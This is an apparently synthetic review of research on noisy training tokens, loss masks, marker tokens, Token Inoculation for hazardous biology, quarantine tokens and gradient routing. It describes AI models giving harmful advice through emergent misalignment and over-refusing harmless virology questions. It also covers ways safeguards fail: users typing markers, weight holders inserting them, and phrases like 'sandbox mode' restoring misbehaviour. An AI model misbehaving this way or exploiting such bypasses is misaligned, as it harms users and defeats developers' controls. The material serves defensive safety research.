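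At 128 sampled positions, a clean GPT-2-large model gave the original tokens a mean loss of 4.0, the plausible errors 6.6 and the random errors 17.4. A loss of 6.6 means a probability of about one in 735, and 17.4 means about one in 36 million. Dropping high-loss tokens would remove nearly all the random errors, but the plausible ones would be hard to separate from correct tokens, because many correct tokens have losses just as high.

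### The reversal

The first comparison trained GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, from scratch on 9 billion tokens of web text with about 10% of the tokens replaced by either plausible or random errors. When the errors served as both context and targets, the two kinds did similar damage, even though the losses on the error tokens themselves differed widely. Separating the two roles showed that plausible errors did less damage than random ones as targets but more as context, which is why the overall damage was similar.

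The result was consistent across individual passages. Under plausible errors, the model with noisy context did worse than the model with noisy targets on 95.1% of 19,531 held-out windows, whereas under random errors it did better on 99.6% of them.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. They trained SmolLM2, an open model family, from scratch at sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and on 1 to 10 billion tokens. They also continued pretraining Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reversal held in every setting, including in all three seeds of the two settings they repeated.

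| Share of tokens replaced | Extra damage from random errors as targets | Extra damage from plausible errors as context |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A difference of 0.06 in loss corresponds to a difference of about 6% in perplexity. The gap in context damage at the 3% rate is small enough that testing it with several seeds would be useful, but the repeated runs used the 10% rate.

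A simple calculation, which Yuan and colleagues don't give, explains why the damage from targets is so limited. Let $r$ be the share of replaced tokens, $p$ the true probability of the right token and $n$ the probability that the corruption would pick that same token. An ideal model trained on noisy targets gives the right token a probability of

$$(1-r)\,p + r\,n$$

so its loss on clean text rises by at most $-\log(1-r)$. That is 0.105 at a 10% rate and 0.03 at 3%, however improbable the errors are. Random errors come close to this ceiling, because their probability is spread over some 50,000 tokens and almost none of it falls on the right one. Plausible errors stay further below it, because some of the probability they take from the right word goes to words that could have been right elsewhere. The measured gaps between the two kinds as targets are within these ceilings.

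In the context, however, plausible errors are harder to tell from correct words than random errors are. Suppose that "integral" is the correct next word after some prefix 0.5% of the time, and is also one of the roughly 28 words from which the plausible corruption picks there. At a 10% corruption rate, an "integral" at that point is an error about 44% of the time, compared with about one time in 2,200 under random corruption. A model trained on plausible errors therefore does best to rely much less on such words, and it continues to do so on clean text, where they are always correct. A model trained on random errors can learn to ignore the obvious nonsense and keep using everything else. This probably explains a large part of the reversal, though the experiments don't test it directly.

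Noise also does less harm when it is separate from real sentences. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, added random tokens to GPT-2's training data as separate text. Even when a fifth of the data was random, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. No clean sentence had noise in its context, and the model could recognise a noisy passage from the random tokens already in it, so the noise had little effect on its predictions for ordinary text.

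### Fit to the prefix and fit to what follows

Plausible errors are constructed to fit the text before them, but not necessarily the text after them. Yuan and colleagues varied these two kinds of fit separately. At each position, a 135-million-parameter model scored each candidate word on its probability given the earlier text and on how well the model predicted the next 16 original tokens with that word in place. The candidates were about equally common in general text, so word frequency gave none of them an advantage.

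This gave four sets of errors, one for each combination of good or poor fit to the prefix and good or poor fit to the continuation. The researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 on about 1 billion tokens with each set, once with the errors as targets and once with them as context.

| Effect of a better fit to the prefix | When the continuation fits | When the continuation doesn't fit |
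|---|---|---|
| Damage as targets | Falls | Falls by about as much |
| Damage as context | Falls slightly | Rises |
| The error's own loss | Falls | Falls by nearly as much |

A token's own loss follows the first row. It reflects how well the token fits what came before, and is nearly the same whether the token makes later predictions better or worse. All eight runs used a single seed, so the "slight" fall is less certain than the other results.

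The plausible errors in the main experiment fit the text that followed about as well as the average candidate word. They still did more damage as context than random errors, presumably because even an average wrong word fits that text much worse than the original word did.

An earlier study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on worked arithmetic. They first corrupted digits after computing each solution, which left the later steps unchanged, and the model learned addition perfectly even with 70% of the digits corrupted in every example. When they instead introduced errors during the calculation, the errors carried into later steps, and training failed on every task once the error rate passed one half. The harmful errors were the ones consistent with the text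 that followed, but that text was also wrong, so one early mistake produced many wrong targets. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the text after an error was always the original.

### An exact mask against an exact flag

Yuan and colleagues next asked what to do about plausible errors whose positions are known exactly. They measured the share of the damage that a treatment recovers:

$$\frac{V_{\text{noisy}} - V_{\text{treated}}}{V_{\text{noisy}} - V_{\text{clean}}}$$

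where each $V$ is a model's loss on clean held-out text. If the clean model's loss were 3.20, the noisy model's 3.30 and the treated model's 3.26, the treatment would recover 40% of the damage. A negative share means that the treatment made things worse.

One treatment was the usual loss mask. The other was a marker that they call a reliability flag, adapted from tags that describe whole sentences or documents, which safety researchers also use. It keeps every token and every loss, and changes the vector that represents token $z_i$ when the model reads it:

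$$h_i = e(z_i) + s\,r_{m_i}$$

Here $e(z_i)$ is the token's ordinary vector, $m_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are vectors that the model learns during training, and $s$ is a fixed strength of 0.5. The model predicts each token before reading it, so a token's flag can affect only later predictions. During testing, every token is flagged as reliable.

| Treatment of the errors | GPT-2-large, damage recovered | SmolLM2, damage recovered | GPT-2 test windows improved |
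|---|---|---|---|
| Mask their loss | −13% | −0.3% | 17% |
| Flag them in the input | 39% | 41% | 97% |
| Flag random positions at the same rate | −1% | not reported | not reported |

The last row rules out the possibility that the extra vector helps by itself. The gain comes from flagging the right positions.

In the "integral" case, the mask removes the training example where the model predicts "integral" after "the". It keeps the one where the model reads "the integral" and predicts "equals", although plausible errors do more damage through that example. The mask also discards about a tenth of all targets. When the noise is only in the context, the model still learns that "derivative" was the correct word, whereas a mask gives it no target at that position. The flag doesn't supply the right word either, but it lets the model give the wrong one less weight in later predictions without discounting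 similar words elsewhere.

It is still odd that the mask recovered nothing, because plausible errors do some damage as targets and removing them from the loss should have helped a little. The missing targets may have cancelled that gain, or learning to predict the errors may have made the model better at recognising them in its input. The paper doesn't separate these explanations.

The flag undid only two fifths of the damage, and the model is still trained to write the wrong words. Yuan and colleagues don't report a run that combines the flag with the mask, which seems like the natural next experiment. They also didn't test the mask on random errors, where it might do better because those do more of their damage as targets. In practice, a developer would need a detector to place the flags, and plausible errors are the hardest kind to detect.

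Another experiment also suggests that masking adds little when the training text marks which parts are wrong. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on computer-generated school maths problems in which a special "go back" marker followed each wrong step. At the highest error rate, with about half of the steps containing an inserted error, accuracy averaged 97.5% with the ordinary loss and 97.7% when they masked the errors. Models trained on error-free solutions averaged 91.8%. Masking did reduce the number of wrong steps the models started and then abandoned, which was two to four per problem with the ordinary loss at this error rate.

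### What this means for scores based on a token's own loss

The scores in Rho-1, ESLM, *Token Cleaning* and the long-context methods all depend on how well a token is predicted, and none of them measures how the token affects later predictions. A plausible error can score better than a correct but unusual word. Even if the error's loss is masked, the error stays in the context and can still affect later predictions.

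AlphaToken's score includes a token's effect on later losses. But when Liu and colleagues scored tokens by that effect alone, the Gemma model averaged 52.9, compared with 54.7 when the score was based only on the token's own loss. The mask may be part of the reason, since it doesn't remove a token's effect on later losses.

These results weaken the assumption that low-loss text is clean, though they don't refute Rho-1's gains, because its corpus wasn't full of artificial errors. A developer who removes high-loss tokens or pages will tend to keep errors to which a language model assigns high probability.

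### Text written by a language model

A language model chooses tokens that are probable given the text so far, much as the plausible corruption does. Yuan and colleagues argue that generated text differs from human text because its continuation is written to fit what the model has already chosen. To break that link, they had a frozen model continue human text for 32 tokens and then returned to the original human text. They measured how well the 32 tokens could be predicted and how much those tokens raised the loss on the next human token. The table gives the GPT-2 results.

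| Replacement for the 32 tokens | Mean loss of the replacement | Rise in loss on the next human token |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Generated by ordinary sampling | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| Generated by always taking the most probable token | 1.2 | 9.6 |

A rise of 9.6 means the model gave the next human token a probability about 15,000 times lower than after the original text. After random tokens, the factor was about 600. Fluent text that departs from the original makes a model confident in the wrong continuation, while random tokens leave it unsure.

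The same pattern appeared when they trained models on web text with 10% of its 32-token stretches replaced. For SmolLM2, generated stretches did about 0.05 less damage than random ones as targets and about 0.05 more as context. In ordinary training, where tokens serve as both targets and context, generated text did less damage overall than random tokens. On GPT-2, text sampled from the more probable tokens raised the loss by 0.009, compared with 0.028 for random tokens in the matching run. Text that always took the most probable token raised it by 0.018, compared with 0.025. The most predictable text did about twice the damage of the sampled text, which is a reason not to rank synthetic data by how easily a model predicts it.

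The experiment most closely resembles training on mixed pages, such as an article in which a writer has let a language model fill in a few sentences. Its results apply less to wholly synthetic documents, where the model never has to predict a human sentence from generated text.

### What loss on clean text doesn't measure

Yuan and colleagues measured how well their models predict clean text, but didn't check whether the models write the errors they were trained on. SLUNG and Surprise Masking use masks mainly to keep models from reproducing unwanted training text. A mask can fail to repair a model's predictions and still keep it from reproducing an insult or a password, so the −13% result doesn't contradict those methods' results on suppressing generation.

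The masked text differs too. An insult on a forum isn't an error in the sense used here, because the person who replied had read it and the continuation fits it. A good fit to the prefix made an error more damaging as context only where the continuation didn't fit the error. Masked passages of human text should therefore cause less trouble as context than words a program has swapped in at random places. A false statement that the rest of the page contradicts is probably closer to the plausible errors.

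Some developers also want a model to train on bad context. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes a method that masks the wrong beginning of a solution and computes the loss only on a correct continuation, so that the model learns to recover from its own mistakes. Yuan and colleagues' measure does not capture this ability, because clean held-out text contains no mistakes to recover from.

Noisy context can even improve predictions on clean text when training data are scarce. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. With the ordinary training loss, its held-out loss reached a low of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose as the model memorised the text. When they randomly replaced 15% of the input tokens and kept the targets clean,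 the held-out loss fell to 3.841 after 28 passes. Replacing the same share with a blank placeholder lowered it only to 3.910. Yuan and colleagues mostly trained on each passage once, so noise that makes memorising harder could help their models little.

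## Marking flagged tokens instead of masking them

The training program can put a marker in front of each passage a detector flags, instead of dropping the loss on it. The model trains on all the text and learns what kind of text follows the marker. The developer leaves the marker out when people use the model. The reliability flag that Yuan and colleagues attached to wrong tokens works on the same principle.

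### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared markers with several other uses of the same scores. They trained models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The models were meant to avoid toxic language, personal information, or Python code that violates the PEP 8 style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence, or every line of code. The toxicity score came from a classifier, and the other two scores were the number of detected problems per character.

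Filtering averaged the scores over a document and discarded the worst documents. The unlikelihood loss penalised every token in a low-scoring sentence. Reward-weighted regression multiplied the loss on a sentence by

$$w = e^{R/\beta}$$

where $R$ is zero for a clean sentence and negative otherwise, and $\beta$ controls how fast the weight falls. Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the model's own running estimate of the score at each token. Conditional training, as Korbak and colleagues call marking, put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence and kept the ordinary loss on all of it. It worked much better with markers on sentences than with one marker per document.

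With ordinary training, 4,096 generated samples had an average toxicity of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1. Marking reduced this about thirteenfold, to 0.0011. The table shows how each method affected general language ability, measured by fine-tuning the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Method | Treatment of flagged text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
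|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ordinary loss | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Markers | ordinary loss after a "bad" marker | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | discarded with its document | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | penalised | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Reward-weighted | smaller weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| Advantage-weighted | smaller weight, adjusted per token | 66.0 | 72.7 |

Filtering produced the cleanest code and kept more programming ability than markers did, and the unlikelihood loss held up best against prompts designed to draw out toxic text. But markers were the only method that no other method beat on both unwanted output and general ability in any of the three tasks.

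The two weighted losses barely reduced unwanted output, largely because of their settings, so the result may not hold for soft weighting in general. For toxicity, $\beta$ was 1 and $R$ can't go below −1, so a sentence that the classifier is certain is toxic still keeps 37% of its weight. For personal information, $\beta$ was 10, so a sentence with one detected item in 100 characters keeps 99.9% of its weight, which is almost the same as ordinary training. Korbak and colleagues chose these values by tuning, so sharper weights may have hurt in other ways. The low GLUE scores of the weighted toxicity models may also be partly due to batch size, since those models trained with batches 16 times as large as the others and therefore made far fewer updates.

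The study has no run with plain loss masking. In theory, marking and masking teach the model the same thing about acceptable text. After a "good" marker, the model sees only acceptable replies in training, so it minimizes its loss by giving them all the probability, as it does when the abusive replies are masked. But marking also teaches the model to write abuse after a "bad" marker. If a prompt breaks off in the middle of an insult, a model trained with masking has had no training on how to continue it, but one trained with marking has had plenty, which the "good" marker at the start of the sentence has to outweigh.

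The paper gives a strict cut-off of 0.00056 for the "bad" marker. If that is a toxicity probability, a sentence that the classifier rates 99.9% likely to be harmless still counts as bad. A document filter that applied this cut-off to single sentences would discard a lot of good text. The cut-off is workable for markers because the model still learns from the marked sentences.

Using markers from the start of training also worked better than adding them later. Korbak and colleagues trained some models normally on half or nine tenths of the text and used markers only for the rest. The number of detected items of personal information per character was 0.0013 with markers from the start, 0.0018 with markers for the last half, and 0.0023 with markers for the last tenth. Under automated attacks on the same task, the fully marked model took ten rounds to become as leaky as a late-marked model was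 after one. The attacks still grew more effective with every round against all the methods.

### Hazardous biology behind a marker

Lee and colleagues used a marker for knowledge instead of style. Their method, Token Inoculation, further trains a finished chat model on 5,000 documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, along with 10,000 general ones. They put a marker directly before each hazardous sentence.

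To build their hazard score, they collected 1,000 sentences with laboratory terms such as "plasmid" and "CRISPR", and 1,000 with clinical terms such as "patient" and "mortality". They used a small model to turn each sentence into a vector, then subtracted the average clinical vector from the average laboratory one to get a direction. A sentence scores highly if its own vector points that way. At the threshold they used, 40.5% of the sentences in the biology documents got a marker. The paper prints one of these, about certain immune cells keeping the Epstein-Barr virus under control. That is ordinary immunology, so the score's precision as a measure of danger is probably low.

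The loss is the ordinary one, except that it leaves out the markers themselves:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \notin M} \ell_i$$

where $M$ is the set of marker positions. This is loss masking applied to the label instead of the labelled text. The model learns to use the marker as context but never learns to write it. Korbak and colleagues had kept their markers in the loss, so they had to block the model from writing them during generation.

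Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. The data contain 2,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology with the marker directly before the correct answer, 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no marker, and about 7,100 general examples. Because the questions are reused, the marker is the model's only cue for whether to answer or refuse.

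The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model. The hazard test is WMDP-Bio, and the general score is a weighted average over biology, virology and non-scientific subjects from MMLU. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Training | Hazardous biology | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
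| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| Refusals only, no marker | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 22.9 | 72.7 |

Teaching only the refusals suppressed hazardous answers most, but the model also refused many harmless questions. Both stages of the method contributed. When the marker was used only in fine-tuning, hazardous accuracy fell no further than 36.9.

RMU is close behind on these numbers, but the two models fail differently. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options and let the models write freely, the RMU model refused almost nothing and gave mostly wrong answers. Some of those answers still contained usable detail, such as procedures or quantities. At least one of three language-model judges found such detail in 13.8% of the RMU model's responses and 6.9% of the Token Inoculation model's. Refusal training without a marker had a lower rate, 3.5%, but that model also refused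 48% of virology questions, compared with 30% for Token Inoculation.

### Who can insert the marker

Lee and colleagues assume that, in deployment, the model runs on the company's own servers and only the company can write the marker. They tested the model with the marker added by the company, with no marker, and with the marker typed into a question by a user. These runs used the chat format, so the figures differ from those above.

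| Condition | Hazardous biology, correct | General biology, correct | Virology, correct | Virology, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2 | 89.6 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| Company inserts the marker | 80.4 | 84.9 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| No marker | 10.1 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 25.3 |
| User types it, and the software recognises it | 8.2 | 57.9 | 37.3 | 38.0 |
| User types it, and the software splits it into pieces | 2.3 | 44.8 | 15.7 | 77.7 |

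The model retains all the hazardous knowledge, and the marker gives access to it. A company could therefore serve both the public and vetted researchers with one model, inserting the marker only for the researchers. Rathi and Radford's plan for vetted users needs a second model, trained further on the text withheld from the first.

Without the marker, ordinary users lose more than the earlier average suggests. In these runs, accuracy on general biology fell by 23 points, while accuracy on non-scientific subjects rose from 79.4 to 89.2, perhaps because the fine-tuning data included general multiple-choice questions. An average over all three subjects would hide most of the loss in biology.

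Typing the marker didn't help an attacker, because in fine-tuning it always appeared at the start of the model's answer, where a user's message can't reach. Services that let customers write the opening words of the reply would have to strip the marker there. The typed marker did have a side effect, most extreme in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 99% of non-scientific questions when they contained the marker. Someone who could insert the marker into text that other people's assistants read could make those assistants refuse questions in the same way.

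None of this protects a model whose weights are public. Anyone with the weights can insert the marker wherever they like, and a new special token is easy to find in a model's vocabulary. Lee and colleagues exclude this case from their claims. Even after they added a round of refusal training on jailbreak prompts, the model given the marker still answered 43.6% of the open-ended hazardous questions correctly, about the same rate as the original model.

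### A learned quarantine token

Markers can also keep a model from generalising bad behaviour in its training data to other contexts. Fine-tuning a model on harmful advice often makes it misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tries to tie that misbehaviour to a new token with no prior meaning.

The researchers first gave the token a meaning by training a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of the model's original pretraining text. The documents described AI systems that behave badly in a special quarantine mode, named by the token, and well outside it. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations with dangerous medical, financial or sports advice, and put the token in the system prompt. The responses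 also had a harmless property that the model was supposed to keep, such as being in German or in the style of Shakespeare.

When the token was absent at test time, the model gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a baseline that had the same system prompts but not the documents or the learned token. On six tests of other misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The harmless styles carried over to other settings. When the token was put back in the system prompt, both kinds of misbehaviour returned to about the baseline's level, so the training had tied the misbehaviour to the token without removing it.

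The link to the token is loose, however. The researchers tried system prompts that resembled the training prompts but didn't contain the token.

| System prompt at test time | Harmful advice | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| "quarantine mode", in ordinary words | 51% | 37% |

The ordinary word "quarantine" undid nearly all of the protection. A company could keep users from typing a special token, but it could not keep them from mentioning a sandbox, and many coding assistants run in one.

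Masking the loss on the quarantine token itself also mattered. In the main experiments, the researchers set the loss to zero wherever the quarantine token was the next token to predict, as Lee and colleagues did with their token. They then trained a second model the same way, except that it also learned to predict the token. The two models behaved equally well before the harmful fine-tuning. Afterward, the masked model was markedly safer and kept slightly more general ability, while the harmless styles carried over about equally well in both.

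This is a surprisingly large effect for a mask that covers one vocabulary entry, and the researchers say they don't understand the mechanism. One guess is that a model trained to predict the token learns to recognise situations where the token is likely to appear. The model could then behave as if it were in quarantine mode when the token is merely plausible, which is the same kind of leak that the word "sandbox" causes. If so, the unmasked model should be more sensitive to such words than the masked one, which would be easy to test.

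The method also didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and results on a 550-billion-parameter one were mixed. Adding documents helped only up to 300 million tokens, after which harmful advice became more common again. Documents about harmless modes, such as one in which the AI steers every conversation towards baking, also reduced misbehaviour somewhat, so part of the effect comes from having any special context. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during the harmful fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives dangerous advice, reduced harmful advice more and did about as well on the other tests. It also needs no new token or synthetic documents, so for now the learned token is hard to recommend over it.

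### Markers that come after the mistake

In the synthetic maths problems of Ye and colleagues, the marker "go back" comes after each wrong step. Masking the wrong steps made almost no difference to accuracy, probably because the marker makes each error part of a useful example of correction. The model learns to write an occasional wrong step, but it also learns to detect the error and return to the right path, and the final answer depends only on the steps it doesn't retract.

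This works because an abandoned step in a calculation adds only a few tokens, whereas an insult has already reached the reader by the time the model retracts it. Lee and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues on a reset token, which a model can write to undo its response when it detects that the response has become unsafe. A chat service using this token would have to hold text back until it was clear that no reset was coming, or users would see the withdrawn text. For private strings and hazardous instructions, a marker has to come before the text to be of much use.

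The maths problems were also well suited to markers, since a program had inserted the errors and their exact positions were known. Ordinary web pages contain few such corrections, so a developer would need a detector to add them.

### Confining what flagged tokens teach

Gradient routing uses token labels to control where in the network the model learns particular content. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and Shilov and colleagues developed it further in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). The developer sets aside some parameters for the unwanted subject, trains on all the text, and then deletes those parameters.

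In its simplest form, the update to the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_j m_j \odot \nabla_\theta\,\ell_j$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_j$ is a list with a 0 or a 1 for each parameter, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For an ordinary token, every entry of $m_j$ is 1. Loss masking sets every entry to 0 for a flagged token. Gradient routing sets the entries to 1 for the reserved parameters and to 0 for all the others, so the model still learns from the flagged token but stores what it learns in the reserved part.

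Suppose that learning to write the insult in the six-token passage means raising its logit by 3. In ordinary training, the reserved part and the rest of the network might each contribute 1.5. Deleting the reserved part would then leave the odds of the insult about 4.5 times as high as before training. With routing, the reserved part contributes all 3, so deleting it returns the odds to their original value.

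This suits open models better than a marker does, because the developer can publish the version without the reserved part and keep the complete one for vetted users. An attacker with the public weights then has no marker to look for. But in the simple version above, the loss on "because" still trains the whole network to process the insult, as it does under loss masking, so some knowledge of a flagged subject can build up outside the reserved part. If useful skills end up in the reserved part, deleting it removes them too, so Anthropic's warning about entangled abilities also applies here.

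### What each approach gives up

Lee and colleagues argue that hazardous and harmless biology share words, concepts and causes, so any method that removes one damages the other. As evidence, they varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Over 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (rank correlation 0.54). The correlation is moderate, and the experiment doesn't include a model that never learned the subject, which is what a filter aims to produce. They also object that a developer who filters pretraining data has to train again whenever the definition of "hazardous" changes. They acknowledge that changing what their own marker covers also requires marking the text and training again, though this takes far less compute than pretraining.

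Defenders of filtering can reply that a safeguard should still work when something goes wrong. If a thief copies the weights and inserts the marker, or a configuration error inserts it, a marked model answers 80% of the hazardous questions correctly, while a filtered model still lacks most of the knowledge needed to answer them. Rathi and Radford showed that an attacker with the weights can restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning on a modest amount of text. But that attacker has to find suitable papers and run the training, whereas inserting a marker takes one line of code.

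A marker therefore makes most sense for a closed model whose owner wants to sell the knowledge to some customers, and removal makes most sense for a model that anyone can download. Toxic language is a less clear case. A model can be rude without any special knowledge, so deleting toxic text protects less, and masks and markers are both attractive because they let the model keep reading it. No one seems to have compared masks and markers on the same toxic text. Korbak and colleagues did not test loss masking, and Wang and colleagues did not test markers in their SLUNG experiments.

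The detector's mistakes also affect each approach differently. When a detector flags a harmless sentence, removal loses the sentence for good, and masking loses one chance to learn from it. With a marker, vetted users can still reach what the model learned from it, but ordinary users may get a refusal. When Lee and colleagues marked 86% of the biology sentences instead of 40.5%, accuracy on virology fell, and when they marked only 25%, the model answered more hazardous questions correctly. Missed sentences are a problem for every method, because the model then trains on hazardous text as if it were ordinary text.
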